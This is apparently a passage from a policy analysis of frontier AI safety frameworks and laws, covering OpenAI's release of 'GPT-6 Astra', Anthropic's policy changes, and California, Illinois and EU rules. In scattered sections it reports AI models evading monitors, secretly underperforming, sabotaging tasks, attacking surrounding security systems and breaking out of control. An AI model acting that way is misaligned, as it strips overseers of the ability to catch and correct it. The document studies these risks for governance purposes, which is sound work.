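OpenAI acted quickly on its early evidence, publishing its warning the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. Version 2 does not require the company to announce a threshold crossing before release. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

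#### Why OpenAI considered the release consistent with its framework

OpenAI argued that it had put in place the safeguards a Critical model needed. On 1 September, it said that both during development and before deployment, these safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attacking such targets, and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model took on its own. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model.

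OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company compiled an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the advisory group's recommendation and the leaders' decision. These are the steps Version 2 requires. OpenAI published a summary and withheld details that might help attackers.

The post of 1 September does not mention the instruction to halt. OpenAI presumably reasoned that the instruction no longer applied because the company had now specified the safeguards. That reading fits the wording of Version 2, which doesn't say where OpenAI must specify them or in how much detail. But OpenAI never added a Critical standard to the framework. The aims it published contain no figures, and the terms "robustly" and "rapidly" are as vague as "sufficiently minimize".

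OpenAI gave safety and alignment jobs priority in the move to more secure systems. That makes more sense than stopping all development of Astra until it had published a full standard, as a literal reading of the instruction would have required, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is also development. Astra resisted 91.5% of the attempts in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A complete halt could have prevented some of the work that produced this improvement.

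OpenAI therefore probably followed the literal wording of its framework, but the framework gave outsiders little help in predicting what the company would do. Someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would not have expected OpenAI to release its first Critical model two days after giving it that label.

#### What OpenAI restricted

OpenAI released Astra in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in the company's Daybreak Access programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could initially use it for advanced cyber work, but OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

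The system card shows the effect of the restrictions by comparing Astra's results on several kinds of cyber task with its normal safeguards and with Daybreak Blue access. Of the tasks that involved building a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% with normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. For cyber red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with permission, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

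So the public version is much less useful for attacks, as long as users can't get around the safeguards, but it's also less useful for defence. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own systems (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

The evidence on misalignment is more mixed. OpenAI gave both models very hard or impossible tasks, along with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests when run without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that not observing failures does not show a model is reliable in other settings.

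Astra was also harder to monitor. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). This matters because monitoring is meant to catch whatever alignment training misses. Version 2 includes a fitting response, requiring safeguards that hold up even against a model able to undermine them, but lists it in a column of "potential" responses. OpenAI released Astra with the monitoring in place and continued to investigate the problem.

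### A halting rule for a case like Astra

A more exact rule would start the clock when a company first has serious evidence, and would say which kinds of work may continue. For example:

If the company cannot rule out that a model has reached the highest capability threshold, it stops all use and training of that model, and of any stronger one, within 48 hours. Isolated safety testing and training to reduce dangerous behaviour may continue. Other work resumes when further tests rule out the threshold, or when the company has published its required safeguards and an outside reviewer has confirmed they work. The board's safety committee must approve any restart. The company announces a halt within three days and a restart on the day it happens.

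Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to stop most work on Astra by the evening of 8 August. It could have continued the safety training, but it would have had to publish the safeguards and get an outside review before restarting its large run on 28 August. A company would also gain no advantage by delaying its final conclusion, since the halt applies while the company is still unsure.

The drawback is that the company will sometimes halt work because of a model that turns out to be below the threshold. With two such alarms a year, each taking four weeks to resolve, it would lose about 15% of the year's work on its strongest models. It could reduce the lost time by preparing the safeguards early or paying for faster tests, both of which would also make the public safer. A company unwilling to accept the delays could choose a longer deadline or a narrower halt, and outsiders would then know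 what it had chosen.

An outside reviewer may not be available at short notice, and could face pressure to approve a restart if the company is paying them. The company would need to appoint a reviewer before an emergency and agree on what information they could see. If some safeguards have to stay secret, the company could publish the result each one must achieve and give the reviewer the details.

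### OpenAI's rewrite of its framework

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework and to involve outside organisations. It said the new version would cover monitoring, alignment and security during both training and deployment, and would better reflect the environments models operate in. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that applies its strictest rules only after a test has revealed a dangerous ability protects poorly against that kind of underestimate.

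By 9 November, OpenAI's Safety page still didn't have the replacement promised twelve weeks earlier. OpenAI has instead announced new practices one at a time, such as safety cases and its stage-by-stage reviews. Some are stricter than Version 2, but because they are spread across blog posts, readers cannot easily tell which are permanent commitments and which only describe OpenAI's current practice.

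The other two risk areas have the same gap at the Critical level. In biology, OpenAI has started to prepare for that level. It is developing four detailed threat scenarios, has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts, and has set preliminary test scores that would suggest a model was near the threshold. On one test, about how coronaviruses enter cells, the indicative score is 0.75, and two versions of Astra scored 0.42 and 0.45. OpenAI therefore has a fairly exact warning signal for a level whose required safeguards it has not published. If a model exceeded the indicative scores now, the company would face the same problem it had with Astra.

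The new version should also specify who prepares the evidence for a halt. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Version 2 sets out the advisory group's duties but does not guarantee a particular team, staff or budget to produce the reports the group relies on. Even if the Financial Times was right, disbanding the team would not clearly have violated the framework.

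### Anthropic's Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's original pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic mainly cited competition. It argued that if careful developers stopped and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and those who had stopped would be less able to do useful safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also no longer thought it could specify in advance which evidence and safeguards would be enough. It separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do.

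OpenAI's leaders have since described a similar difficulty. InfoCom reports that they said pausing training had hurt OpenAI competitively, and that the company had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. They want shared standards so that taking more precautions doesn't put a company behind.

This is a real problem, but requiring a pause only from a company with a significant lead may mean that no company has to pause. Suppose three companies are within two months of one another, and each counts six months as a significant lead. If all three adopted Anthropic's condition, none would have to pause, however dangerous their models became. The condition is least likely to require a pause when competition is closest, which is when companies are most likely to cut corners.

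A company worried about stopping alone could make a different promise, to pause if its closest competitors also agreed to pause and let outsiders verify it. If all three companies made this promise, they could stop together without any of them losing its competitive position. The promise wouldn't lead to a pause if one company refused, and verification would be difficult, but it would give the others a reason to negotiate.

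The news site Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. This was close to the truth about what Anthropic had promised, but wrong as a prediction, since Anthropic paused some of its training that summer and later delayed its next model's pretraining. Anthropic was still willing to stop, but outsiders could no longer point to a rule requiring it to. A pledge is most useful when stopping is expensive and the company would rather continue, and the pauses of 2026 don't show what Anthropic would do then.

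#### Roadmaps and risk reports

Version 3.0 replaces the old pledge with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out Anthropic's goals for improving safety and security. Anthropic publishes these goals and reports on its progress, but does not treat them as binding. A Risk Report assesses the dangers of Anthropic's models and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable.

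Anthropic's rules for risk reports are much more exact than its rules for stopping. The reporting rules set the interval between reports, the number of employees who see the full text, and how long outside reviewers have to comment. This makes it hard for Anthropic to hide a weak argument from its own staff, but the rules don't specify what must happen if a reviewer finds the argument unconvincing. Anthropic could publish the criticism, disagree with it and continue.

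This could still work better than a strict pledge that the company would rewrite under pressure. Staff who read an alarming report might refuse to continue, and customers or governments might intervene. But it depends on people outside the decision being willing and able to act. It would help to also require the company to pause training or release if an outside reviewer concluded that a report did not support continuing it. The pause would last at least until the company's board had published a reply.

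Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July. The changes to its thresholds for novel weapons and automated research make it clearer when each applies, but not what Anthropic would stop once a model crossed it.

### Rules for revising a framework

A company can avoid a halt by changing the rule that requires it. Frameworks do need revision, so any weakening of a commitment should be easy to see before it takes effect.

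OpenAI promises to "review and potentially update" its framework at least once a year. It could keep that promise by reading the document, changing nothing and telling no one. The advisory group reviews proposed changes, and OpenAI's leaders approve them under the same process as any other decision. A leader who wants to release a model can therefore also approve a change to the rule that prevents its release.

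Version 2 includes a change log with twelve entries, some of them candid. In one, OpenAI writes that it will "deprioritize safety drills" and explains that it prefers continuous testing. In another, it writes that it will "clarify our focus on marginal risk". This understates the change, because the main text adds a new exception in the clause about rivals' releases.

A useful log would show the old and new wording side by side, label each change as stricter, looser or neutral, give the evidence behind it, and name the people who approved it. As xAI's deleted thresholds suggest, the log should also show how current models fare under both versions. OpenAI's Astra system card comes closer to this. Its entries are dated, and in one from 22 September OpenAI reports that it corrected a set of health results because the earlier tests had been misconfigured.

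A company might also have to publish any looser rule 30 days before using it, but could apply stricter rules immediately. Anthropic made four revisions in the 134 days after Version 3.0, or about one every 34 days, so a 30-day notice period for every change would mean that its policy almost always had a change pending. Requiring notice only for looser rules would avoid most of that delay.

The notice period should also apply when a company fills in a missing standard after a model has crossed a threshold. Filling in the standard can end a halt, so it has much the same effect as loosening a rule. If OpenAI had published a full Critical standard on 7 August, a 30-day notice period would have delayed Astra's release by only three days, to 6 September. If it had published one on 1 September, the release would have been delayed until 1 October. This would give companies a good reason to write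 their hardest rules before they need them.

The old rule should continue to apply to any model that has already triggered it, unless someone who is independent of the release decision and has no stake in the release agrees that the rule was mistaken. If the old rule stopped applying, a company could wait out the 30 days and release the same model under the weaker rule. The exception would still let the company correct a bad threshold.

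## What laws require a framework to spell out

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days, along with a justification. The 30 days appear to run from the change itself, so a company could release a model under a looser rule and explain the change four weeks later.

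SB 53 was the first state law designed to address potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework.

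### California's ten topics

The full text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics. The company has to describe how it "approaches" each one. It decides most of the substance itself.

| Topic | What the company decides |
|---|---|
| National and international standards, and industry best practices | Which ones to adopt |
| Capability thresholds for catastrophic risk | How many to set, how to word them and how high to put them |
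| Mitigations | Which ones to use and how well they must work |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | What counts as adequate, and as extensive |
| Assessment by third parties | Who does it, and how often |
| Updates to the framework | What triggers one, beyond a yearly review |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Which attackers the security must withstand |
| Critical safety incidents | How to identify and respond to them |
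| Internal governance | Who makes decisions and who checks them |
| Risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight | How much risk to accept |

A company could cover all ten topics without writing a halting rule. It must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but the law does not require it to hold the model back if those safeguards are inadequate. The company also does not have to state a probability of harm that it would refuse to accept.

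The law is more exact about what counts as a catastrophic risk. Besides giving severity figures, it excludes risks from information that the public can already find, in much the same form, from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss dangerous biological advice because a rival's chatbot already gives it. Google's framework is looser, since it lets the company take rivals' models into account.

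A company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A company that promises tests every three months is in breach if it misses one quarter, but if it promises only "regular" tests, the attorney general first has to persuade a court what "regular" means. This gives companies a reason to promise less. The maximum penalty per violation is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the law's revenue threshold.

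Some precise thresholds may exist without being public. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, a company may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Outsiders would often miss a breach of even a clear rule, because most testing happens inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. A precise framework makes it easier for them to recognise a violation.

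### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure of both California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Mondaq concludes that a company could run a single compliance programme for all three states.

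New York set a 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois adopted the same deadline (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but its larger addition is a compulsory audit. The Illinois bill had little opposition in the legislature, with votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). OpenAI also endorsed it.

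From 1 January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

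Legal summaries of the act differ on how much of the audit the public will see. Levi and colleagues write that the company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report with a summary, while Mondaq mentions only a "high-level summary". A summary might give little more than the auditor's conclusion, but a redacted report could also show how the auditor interpreted a vague threshold.

In Illinois, auditors will have to check much of a company's conduct against the company's own framework, whereas financial auditors check accounts against rules that somebody else wrote. If a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model gives "meaningful uplift", the auditor must either accept the company's interpretation of that phrase or choose another and defend it. If several auditors settled on similar interpretations, the phrase could acquire an agreed meaning without any change in the law. But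 a company whose framework says it "may" run a certain test could skip the test every year and still get a clean report.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The audits should produce better evidence of whether companies keep their promises, but companies will still decide how much to promise.

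### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, its term for harms on a very large scale. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

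The Code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to address four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers may also take account of how the model tends to behave, or of estimates of the risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Astra has reached the top cyber level in OpenAI's main policy, so that policy alone would no longer meet this requirement.

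Under the Code, the tiers are part of the acceptance criteria a company uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The company must explain how it will apply them and why doing so keeps each risk, and all the risks together, at an acceptable level. It may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it makes that finding itself. SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

When a company applies the criteria, it must leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but a company can work it out. Suppose its limit is a 20% success rate on a set of dangerous tasks. The company believes that its tests measure about three quarters of a model's true success rate, and that better tools will raise the true rate by half within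 a year. A measured rate of 10% then implies a true rate of about 13% today and 20% in a year, so the company should act when it measures 10%.

Signatories must also forecast when they will build a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must state their assumptions. A regulator could compare these forecasts with what happened. A company that was repeatedly surprised, as OpenAI was by the model that broke into Hugging Face, would have to explain why its next forecast deserved more trust.

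The full framework goes to the EU's AI Office, and the company publishes a summarised version only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. This may explain why the 2026 compliance documents from OpenAI and xAI both refer to acceptance criteria without specifying what would be acceptable, and regulators may have more detail than the public.

### Capability thresholds in California and the EU

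SB 53's clause on thresholds is one sentence long. The table shows it next to the Code's rules for risk tiers, which serve the same purpose.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Describe the approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" | Define tiers for each of the four named risks |
| What the threshold is for | Finding out whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | Deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable |
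| What it measures | Capabilities | Capabilities, with the option of adding behaviour or risk estimates |
| Number of levels | "may include multiple-tiered thresholds" | At least one that the model has not reached |
| Measurability | Not mentioned | Required |
| Safety margin | Not mentioned | Required, with no set size |
| Forecast | Not mentioned | Required, with assumptions |
| Reasons for the chosen level | Only when the company makes a material change | Required from the start |
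| Effect of crossing | The company describes how it applies mitigations | The company describes the mitigations for each tier and proceeds only if the risk is acceptable |
| Who sets the level | The company | The company |
| Who sees it | The public, with redactions | The AI Office, and the public in summary where necessary |

Suppose a company wrote that a model crosses its threshold when the company's experts conclude that the model could cause a catastrophe. This describes a way of defining and assessing a threshold, so it might satisfy SB 53. It should fail under the Code, because nobody could measure such a threshold.

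A threshold of 20% on a fixed set of tasks could pass under both European and California law, even if it were far too high. In Europe, the company would have to justify the number, and the AI Office could reject a poor justification. In California, the number becomes binding once the company publishes it, but the company doesn't have to explain why it chose 20% instead of 5%.

Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons is whether a model can "significantly help" someone with basic training, and it is less clear whether this is measurable. A company could argue that it is, because experts can run trials and judge the results. A strict regulator might reply that two teams could run the same trial and disagree. The Code doesn't settle this, since a threshold can be "measurable" without containing a number.

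### How much detail California should require

SB 53 does not expressly give any agency the power to decide how detailed a framework must be. The Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions of covered models and companies. Neither has a clear mandate to reject a framework because its thresholds are vague, so California would have to settle how much detail is required through guidance, lawsuits or new legislation.

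In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat the level of detail as one of the design choices California has to make early, which they expect to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Their case for SB 53 starts from the dilemma that acting too soon may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules.

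That purpose suggests that a framework should give at least enough detail for someone outside the company to check its claims. The statement "We test models for dangerous biological abilities" gives a reviewer almost nothing to check. If the company names the test, the score it would consider worrying and how much effort its testers put into elicitation, the reviewer can repeat the test or at least criticise it. Companies could give the most sensitive details to the state in confidence, as they already do with their summaries of internal risks.

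The report also calls for a stronger system for evaluating models and for fuller information on serious incidents. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in what the law requires frameworks to spell out. One writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That argument is stronger against writing a test score into a statute than against requiring each company to publish one, because a company can revise its score in a day and, under SB 53, has 30 days to explain the change.

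### Thresholds set outside the company

California may soon take some of these decisions away from companies. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. One proposal was to have independent third parties write the companies' safety plans (Random Length News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026). Another was to have an outside organisation verify each framework against standards it considered adequate (TheWrap, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*).

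The resulting recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, go further. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, Random Length News reports. It could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and it could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

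CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several more specific proposals:

- The state would license auditors, and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise.
- State officials might assign auditors to companies, so that companies no longer chose their own.
- Developers would disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development.
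- Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days.

Assigning auditors would address a problem that METR has encountered in doing this kind of work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they are invited back.

None of these recommendations is law. Legislators can introduce bills starting 7 December, but someone would still have to choose the standards. A state standard could set a precise capability threshold for every company, or it could just require "adequate" safeguards, which would change little.

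As an alternative, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Shared thresholds would let outsiders compare the three companies and make it harder for any of them to gain an advantage by setting a lower standard. But the companies would be writing their own rules, and could agree on thresholds so high that none of their current models crossed them.

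Such a body could have legal influence even without government backing. The first topic SB 53 requires a framework to cover is how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the body's thresholds came to count as best practice, companies might write them into their frameworks, and California could then penalise a company for ignoring them.

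Congress has passed no equivalent of the state laws. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced model. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation lists minimum requirements for any federal law, the first of which is safety standards "not set by developers alone". The group accepts that the companies' technical expertise should inform those standards.

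### A federal test with unpublished criteria

The US government already has a framework for testing frontier models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House had finished the framework by the beginning of August but had not released it by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Participation is voluntary, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part.

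OpenAI submitted Astra for review, and Sam Altman called the process "productive". Nobody outside the process knows the criteria, so the public can't tell whether Astra met them or whether a model could fail. It is also unclear which models the government wants to see. Mondaq reports that the order set no training-compute threshold and left the choice of models to the director of the National Security Agency.

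The White House's criteria may be excellent, since government specialists can use classified weapons information that companies don't have. It could publish the abilities it tests for, the result that would cause concern and what happens after such a result, while keeping the test questions secret. Publishing the questions could help attackers or let developers train their models on the answers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to release the framework.

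SB 53 has roughly the opposite weakness. It makes companies publish their rules, but lets them write rules that say little.

### What enforcement has shown so far

The most direct dispute over detail concerns OpenAI's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. In it, OpenAI commits to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk and assigning it a tier from one to three for each. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra give no tiers. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with the law.

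OpenAI did publish assessments of these models under its Preparedness Framework. However, the Midas Project points out that the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that the summer's incidents made most urgent. OpenAI could argue that it assigned the tiers but kept them private. SB 53 requires a company to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, so a court might have to decide whether a summary can leave out the tier. OpenAI could owe at most $3 million if each model counted as one violation, or $12 million if each of the 12 missing tiers did.

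The watchdog could make this complaint only because OpenAI had promised something specific. The watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company that never mentioned numbered tiers could not be accused of omitting them. SB 53 was in force when xAI dropped its two numerical acceptance criteria in June 2026, but nothing in the law's list of topics clearly prevented the change.

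California has also sued OpenAI, but the case is mainly about the company's conduct and public statements. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the claims are based on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

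The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI has reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of those incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, much less than the maximum penalty for a single breach of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted each misleading statement or affected user. The state is also seeking court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, which could matter more than the penalties.

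SB 53's incident rules did not cover the Hugging Face attack, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Advocates of stricter rules want to lower that threshold, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The law was precise about when a company must report, but its threshold was too high to include the year's best-known AI incident.

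A future case could test whether vague thresholds comply with SB 53. The law penalises a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and its opening findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting". The attorney general could argue that a company has not described how it defines thresholds if nobody else can tell when a model crosses them. The company would probably reply that the legislature left thresholds to developers and required only a description of their approach. No court has ruled on this yet, so companies don't know how little detail the law allows.

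## Arguments for and against more specific frameworks

How much detail a framework needs depends on what readers should be able to do with it. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide, to assess whether its planned response would be adequate, and to check afterwards whether it did what it promised. Readers can test any clause by asking whether it lets them do these three things.

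Two clauses about rechecking a model after release show how the tests work. Google DeepMind wrote in Version 3.0 of its framework that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Microsoft committed to re-evaluating its models at least every six months to see how much fine-tuning and new tools had improved them.

| Test | Google DeepMind: safety cases "may be updated" | Microsoft: re-evaluation at least every six months |
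|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Google decides whether an update is necessary, so an outsider can't tell | A model that Microsoft tests on 1 January will face another test by 1 July |
| Adequacy | Nobody can judge this without knowing what would prompt an update | A critic can argue that six months is too long, but doesn't know which tests Microsoft will run or which results would worry it |
| Verification | Google could do nothing and still be consistent with the clause | A dated test result would settle it, if Microsoft published one |

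Microsoft's clause does well on prediction and verification but only partly meets the adequacy criterion, which is the hardest for any clause to meet. A promise to ask each model one question a year would meet the first two criteria but do almost nothing for safety. To meet all three, Microsoft's clause would also need to name the abilities the company tests for and the test result that would lead to stronger safeguards. Once a clause meets all three, more detail adds little, such as which software Microsoft uses to run its tests.

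### The case for specificity

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds notes that addressing biological and cyber risks before a model's release may take significant resources and lead time. Outsiders can help find problems during that time only if they can see the plan. In April 2025, sixteen months before OpenAI needed a safeguard standard for models at its Critical level, a critic noticed that the company had not written one. Scrutiny doesn't guarantee improvement, and OpenAI didn't fill the gap in time. But the critic could identify the gap only because OpenAI had set out separate requirements for its High and Critical levels.

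Specific rules should also help a company resist commercial pressure. Shortly before a release, employees who want a delay have to argue with colleagues who have a launch date and a revenue forecast to meet. If the company has already agreed on a threshold, those employees can point to it instead of arguing the whole case again. The Forum itself warns that decisions may become more ad hoc without predefined thresholds.

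The record suggests that this protection is modest. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them. A company can still change a specific rule, but the change is easier to see.

Specific wording makes later changes to a framework easier to detect, as Google DeepMind's revisions show. In Version 2.0 of its framework, one threshold for automated research was a substantial acceleration of progress, such as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. In Version 3.0, Google replaced the multiple and the years with a comparison to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues could identify these losses of detail because Version 2.0 had been specific. If Google had written "historical rates"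 from the start, it could have changed its internal standard from a doubling to a quadrupling without changing the framework's text.

Stelling and colleagues found similar changes at xAI between February and August 2025. The company removed a commitment to have external teams test its safeguards, and it replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it "may" do so. The researchers caution that a company can weaken the text of its framework without weakening its internal practice.

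Specificity also makes companies easier to compare. When one company makes a firm commitment, its competitors find it harder to claim that the commitment is impractical. However, for 16 of the 65 criteria in the SaferAI study, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Companies with weaker models may find it easier to make ambitious promises, such as halting at a certain capability, because they don't expect to have to keep them soon. A leading company keeping such a promise when doing so was expensive would be better evidence that the commitment is feasible.

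### The case for flexibility

Companies can reasonably object that nobody knows how to measure many of these risks well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum points out that AI lacks the accident data behind aviation's numerical limits. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, an article from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, similarly argues that legislation should favour disclosure over rigid technical rules because the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour.

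Much of a framework doesn't depend on measuring risk. A company can already specify who decides, how many days they have, what work stops and whom they must tell. Where a clause does depend on measurement, uncertainty is a reason for a wider safety margin. Vague wording doesn't remove the uncertainty, because a company that can't tell whether a model doubles a novice's chance of success can't tell whether it gives "meaningful" help either.

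Companies can also object that precise rules soon go out of date. Bommasani and colleagues recommend letting policymakers change a threshold's value or replace the measure altogether. Their advice concerns the thresholds that determine which developers a law covers, but the same reasoning applies to a company's own thresholds. Constantin reported that OpenAI's framework was only sixteen months old when the company announced plans to rewrite it.

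This is an argument for frequent revision, which companies can manage, since Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in less than five months. It is also easier to notice that a rule is out of date when the rule is precise. If a framework relies on a test on which every new model gets full marks, any reader can see that the company needs a harder one. With a vague term like "meaningful uplift", readers can't tell whether the company has reconsidered what it means in years.

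A more serious objection is that some commitments turn out to be mistaken. Anthropic gave this as one reason for Version 3.0, having concluded that it could not specify in advance which safeguards would be enough. Stelling and colleagues also mention the argument that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. For example, if a precise rule requires a company to stop training for six months whenever its evaluators find a certain ability, the evaluators have a reason to interpret an ambiguous result as a pass, especially if they think the delay is unnecessary.

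A company could reduce this pressure by making the first consequences of a finding small, such as restricting access for a week while it runs more tests. It could also give the decision to people whose pay and promotion don't depend on the release. For commitments that might prove mistaken, the company could promise either to follow the rule or to publish its reasons before departing from it. Its behaviour would be a little harder to predict, but outsiders could still check whether it had kept this promise.

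Much of this disagreement is about what frameworks are for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between helping companies learn to manage risk, which benefits from flexibility, and letting outsiders hold them to account, which requires firm commitments. They don't decide which should take priority. A company could serve both purposes by labelling each clause as a commitment or an experiment. Readers would then apply the three tests only to the commitments, and could easily recognise a framework consisting almost entirely of experiments.

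### Passing a test without reducing the risk

A company can exploit a precise test. A low score on a capability test lets the company avoid extra safeguards, so it might make little effort to elicit what the model can do. To score well on a safeguard test, it might train the model to refuse the specific questions in the test without training it to refuse similar ones.

Models themselves can also make evaluation results misleading. Raman and colleagues cite research showing that models can strategically underperform on evaluations. They add that an advanced model might resist the fine-tuning that evaluators use to reveal its abilities.

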